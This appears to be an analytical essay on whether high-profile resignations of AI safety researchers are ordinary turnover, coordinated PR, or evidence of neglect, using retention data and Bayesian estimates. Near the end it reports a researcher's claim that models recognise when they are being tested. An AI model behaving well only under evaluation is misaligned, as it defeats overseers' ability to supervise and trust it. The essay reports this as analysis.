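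Parker Thayer, a researcher who looked at those first minutes, saw "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Ough reports that Elon Musk replied to Thayer that someone had long been preparing the ground for a "psy op" and that Coxon's thread "was just the match that lit the fire". Musk owns an AI company that competes with both labs Coxon criticised. Thayer has worked for the Capital Research Center, so his findings and the scholarship claim are not really independent. He also pointed out that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety groups, have invested in Anthropic. They say they invested to steer the company. Their investments fit poorly with a conspiracy, since a moratorium of the kind that some safety groups want would cut the value of their shares.

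Wang looked for the organisation behind the wider campaign. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the July 2026 open letter from lab employees. Guidelight's two leaders are Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, was later convicted of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Wang links Adler, who had himself resigned from OpenAI, to effective altruism partly through the Roots of Progress Institute. That link is weak because the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, is best known for championing technological progress.

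These connections show that many people who want to slow AI know one another and share funders. This is normal in politics and also true of their opponents. The investor Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, a student paper that Sacks once edited, and the two men later worked together at PayPal. Goertzel runs AI projects that a pause could stop. Wang's accusation is milder than Goertzel's. He says that effective altruists managed to "instrumentalize" the open letter, the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. Nobody thinks they staged the break-in, and they could also have exploited the resignation without staging it.

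### Coordination, sincerity and truth

Lambert stands between Coxon's defenders and his accusers. He thinks Coxon acted "genuinely and with good intentions" and calls the publicity "an opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. His main reason is that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would spread. He adds that asking allies to amplify an announcement is normal. According to paddo, Amodei's essay also had a coordinated launch, with four chief executives in one news cycle.

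This seems right. Someone who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone within a few years has good reason to call a newspaper first and ask friends to share the post, and so does someone faking the belief for political ends. If both would do this about equally often, it is almost no evidence of whether Coxon is sincere. Better evidence of insincerity would be a message in which he admitted not believing the warning, or a payment that depended on his quitting. Goertzel had every incentive to make the strongest case he could, but he alleges neither and thinks the fear is heartfelt.

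The equity Coxon gave up is more informative, because a cynic would have been less willing to lose it. But it shows at most that Coxon meant what he said. Sincere people are often wrong about the future, and Lambert trusts Coxon's motives without sharing his fear of extinction. The Next Web similarly points out that Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate about something that has never happened, not a measurement.

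A cynical campaign could still spread a true warning. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in seven weeks before Coxon resigned, and whether Hubinger was correct that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence doesn't depend on who publicised his statement. If Sacks proved that a donor had written Coxon's entire thread, people would have good reason to stop trusting Coxon, but Anthropic would still need such a plan.

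## Were the exits ordinary turnover or career moves, and how much do they reveal?

A good share of people in the industry resign every year, and someone who resigns sincerely can still be part of that turnover. The turnover argument therefore doesn't imply that anyone is lying, and outsiders can check part of it against turnover figures.

AI researchers change jobs often. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, although Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, saying the role was taking a toll on her health. Within days, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines in a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty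 problem* (2026). Some researchers move because they want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a public listing. Others fear that AI will soon do much of their work, and want to earn high salaries while they still can.

In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks AI staff, describes researchers leaving to found companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". Five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan about the recent departures there mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in labs about to go public. They did not give safety as a reason. When this many researchers change jobs, some are bound to be worried about AI, and the press will notice the ones who say so.

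### How fast people leave

The most widely quoted retention figures come from an investor. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that puts money into AI start-ups, calculated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The figure was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and don't always update. The figures are also getting old. They cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, when Anthropic was tiny. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the typical Anthropic employee has now been there for only about nine months, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reported. (This mostly reflects rapid hiring and doesn't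 mean that people leave after nine months.)

Zeki's newer data give a rough check on SignalFire's figures. By Zeki's count, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Fast growth raises this ratio even if the share of staff leaving stays the same. Since 2022, Anthropic has grown by an average of 152% a year and OpenAI by 97%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of the technical staff it started the year with and OpenAI about 21%. SignalFire's two-year figures work out to about 11% and 18% a year, so the two sources roughly agree.

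In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. That is a loss of about 14 people, nearly half the group, apparently within about eight months. At the rate SignalFire found for OpenAI as a whole, a group of 30 would have lost about four people in that time.

The comparison is rough. Kokotajlo had left in April and was a critic of the company, and it isn't obvious who counts as working on AGI safety. SignalFire measured the first two years after hiring, while some of the safety staff had been at OpenAI much longer. OpenAI had also just dissolved the superalignment team, and people often leave after losing their manager and team, regardless of what the team worked on. Other parts of the company were losing people too. Fortune (2024) reported that the head of consumer product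 had left and that only three of the 11 founders remained.

Even so, these problems would have to be large to explain the difference. If the normal rate were twice SignalFire's figure, OpenAI would have lost about eight of the 30. So the departures from OpenAI's safety staff in 2024 probably weren't ordinary turnover, though the numbers don't show why people left. Kokotajlo said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", but that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Goldman's list of those who left includes John Schulman, a co-founder, who wrote when he left that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

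The turnover argument is stronger for Anthropic in 2026, where there is no sign of an exodus. A company of 3,000 people with 11% annual turnover would lose about 330 a year, and very few of the people who have left Anthropic have issued warnings. The trade site VKTR reported that two other researchers left to "start something new" in early 2026, around the time Mrinank Sharma resigned.

### Where they went

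Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to continue the same research, and Schulman followed in August. Both moves fit the idea that safety researchers prefer a safer lab, but also the idea that people go where the prospects are best, because Anthropic was becoming the most sought-after employer in the field. SignalFire found that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and that Anthropic's advantage over DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. It attributed this to autonomy, flexible work and Claude's popularity among developers, and didn't mention safety. Machine Brief, a site that covers the industry, calls Anthropic "both the safety play and the performance play". When an employer offers both a stronger commitment to safety and more valuable shares, a researcher's decision to join it is little evidence of which one mattered.

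People have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which makes the destination even less informative. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, and warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" when he announced the move. He and Leike had similar fears but went opposite ways, presumably because each thought he could do more good, or do better, at the company he joined. Schulman left Anthropic for Thinking Machines after only about six months, which looks much more like ordinary turnover.

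Leike's public thread criticizing OpenAI is better evidence of his motives than his move to Anthropic. Someone who only wants a better job has little reason to attack his old employer in public, especially when doing so could put his vested equity at risk, as it could under OpenAI's exit papers then. The thread may have pleased Anthropic, but any lab would have hired him without it because he had helped invent the method that made chatbots usable.

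Other people left for advocacy or independent work. Hinton became a public campaigner. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group. He and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, also wrote to the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith". Adler now helps run a nonprofit that works on AI standards. Advocacy rarely pays as well as a frontier lab, so greed is a poor explanation for these exits. But advocates benefit from attention, and a dramatic exit is a good way to attract it. Some people also gave up less money than others by leaving. Hinton was 75 and could have retired anyway, and Axios pointed out that the Google researchers who resigned over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their vested stock.

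Sharma is the hardest to accuse of careerism. He was not leaving for a rival lab. Tech Brew reported that he said he wanted to become "invisible" and study poetry, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* covered his wish for work that better matched his values. But his letter also reveals the least about his employer. In it he mentions "pressures to set aside what matters most" but doesn't say who applied them or what he had to set aside.

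Some coverage also inflated his rank. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, gave him a title that Anthropic told CNN (2026) he never held. The correction is fair, and the company had obvious reasons to make it. But a team leader can still see a good deal, so the vagueness of his letter is a bigger problem than his rank.

### How far one exit should move an outsider

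The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab neglects safety. Suppose also that a particular researcher has a 10% chance of quitting with a public warning if the lab does neglect safety, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The warning is then five times as likely from a neglectful lab. If the researcher quits, the outsider's belief becomes

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.044 ≈ 68%.

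Now suppose the researcher had feared AI for years before joining and would probably quit sooner or later wherever they worked. The chance of quitting might be 8% at a neglectful lab and 6% at a careful one. The same calculation gives 0.024 / 0.066, or about 36%. Even if the letter were word for word the same, the outsider should hardly change their mind.

Coxon held his views before he worked at any lab and had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his exit looks closer to the second calculation than the first.

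An exit can still be informative when the person already feared AI. Many safety researchers took jobs at frontier labs because they were afraid of AI and thought they could do more from inside. If such a person leaves, something has usually changed. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 expecting the industry to assess long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds and use the results as a template for regulation. He called OpenAI's later opposition to the Californian bill "a betrayal of the plan". He said that his concerns began before the boardroom fight of November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back, but that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". He had feared AI all along but lost trust in the company, so his exit is weak evidence about AI and better evidence about OpenAI.

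Peter Salib, a law professor, took this reasoning further in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on alignment, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had abandoned the work. He considered whether superalignment had simply become an obsolete division whose heads wanted to stay relevant, but rejected this explanation because Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

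That mostly rules out the obsolete-division explanation. But Salib then left only two options, that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or that everyone who left was delusional, and there are others. Leike found a comparable place to do the work within days, so he gave up less by leaving than Salib assumed. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and lost, and a team can lose out when its patron backs the losing side. That is bad for safety, but it doesn't mean the company deliberately decided to abandon it.

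Some dramatic exits are also nearly certain when labs employ so many people. If a lab has 3,000 staff and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an exit in a given year, at least one will happen in about 95% of years (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented and may well be too high. At that rate, the 20,900 research and engineering staff Zeki counts at ten companies would produce about 21 dramatic exits a year, and there have been only a handful of prominent ones in 2026. But outsiders hear about exits from every company, and even at 1 in 7,000, the ten together would have at least one in about 95% of years. As the labs grow, the number of warnings will rise even if no lab becomes more careless. A cluster in one small team, like OpenAI's in 2024, is much harder to explain by chance.

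### People who stay quiet

The absence of a public warning is only weak evidence that a lab is careful. In the first calculation above, the researcher had a 90% chance of not quitting with a warning at a neglectful lab and a 98% chance at a careful one. If the researcher doesn't quit with a warning, the outsider's belief that the lab is neglectful should fall only from 30% to about 28%.

In practice it should fall by even less, because money and contracts hold people back. OpenAI's old exit agreements are the best-known case. Kahn's (2024) sources for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* spoke only anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Fortune (2025) reported that labs were also using strict noncompete agreements, which stop people from moving to a rival. Employees who expect a share sale to make them rich also have good reason to wait for it.

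Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. If many people leave in the next year, some will go because they can now afford to do what they like. Others may have worried about safety for a long time but kept quiet because speaking up could have lost them money. We won't be able to tell from the number of departures how many people belong to each group.

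A company can also be quiet because its dissenters have already left. After Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI, Axios wrote in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) that the exits were at least as likely as not to be the "last gasp of dissent" against the company's strategy of speed. Kokotajlo worried about groupthink among those who stayed. A quiet year at OpenAI after that would therefore have been weak evidence that the company had become more careful.

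### Beliefs, promises and dangers

A resignation might be evidence that a lab's staff are afraid, that a company broke a specific promise, or that AI is dangerous. It is weak evidence of what staff believe, because the people who quit are unlikely to be typical. Statements from people who stay are better evidence, and Coxon's colleagues made such statements after he left.

Resignations have been most useful for checking whether companies kept their promises. Reporters could test Leike's complaint about computing power against OpenAI's pledge to give his team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got anything close to that.

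According to these sources, the team received far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and leadership routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Five sources said access got worse after the boardroom fight, in which the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

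OpenAI's best defence is that the pledge was ambiguous. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, that share would not yet have broken the pledge when Leike left. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so it never reached a fourth year. The company could still say that it pledged the computing power to the problem and not to one team, but then it should be able to show where the power went. It did not respond to Kahn, and the public reply to Leike from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't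 address the pledge.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to Leike, but they described a measurable quantity and named the executives involved, and the company did not contradict them. That is good evidence that Leike's complaint was accurate, though most of the evidence comes from the reporting, not the resignation. The resignation mattered because it drew reporters' attention to the complaint, which they could also have checked if Leike had made it while still employed.

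An exit adds little evidence about how dangerous AI itself is. People inside the labs see models before the public, and Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This matters because a model that behaves well only when tested would be hard to supervise. But the labs have published similar findings about their own models, so nobody needs to rely on Coxon for this. Hinton's change of mind about timing deserves some weight because of what he knows about neural networks, and it would deserve the same weight if he had stayed at Google.

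### Why the audience size is not evidence

Within a day, Coxon's post had drawn about 19 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's, but a warning can spread widely without being correct.

Lichtenberg offers a better explanation, from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In what they call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it to others, who do the same. A cascade can start with something trivial, such as which accounts share a post first, and it works equally well for true and false claims. Once it is under way, a thousand people who agree may be passing on one person's judgement, so it would be a mistake to count them as a thousand separate opinions.

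The public was also readier to listen in September 2026. Opinion in polls had turned against data centres in February and March, around the time of Sharma's exit, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". None of this depended on whether Coxon was right, so a mistaken warning that week could have reached just as many people. Leike's complaint, which reporters could check and largely confirmed, reached about a twentieth of the audience of Coxon's post.
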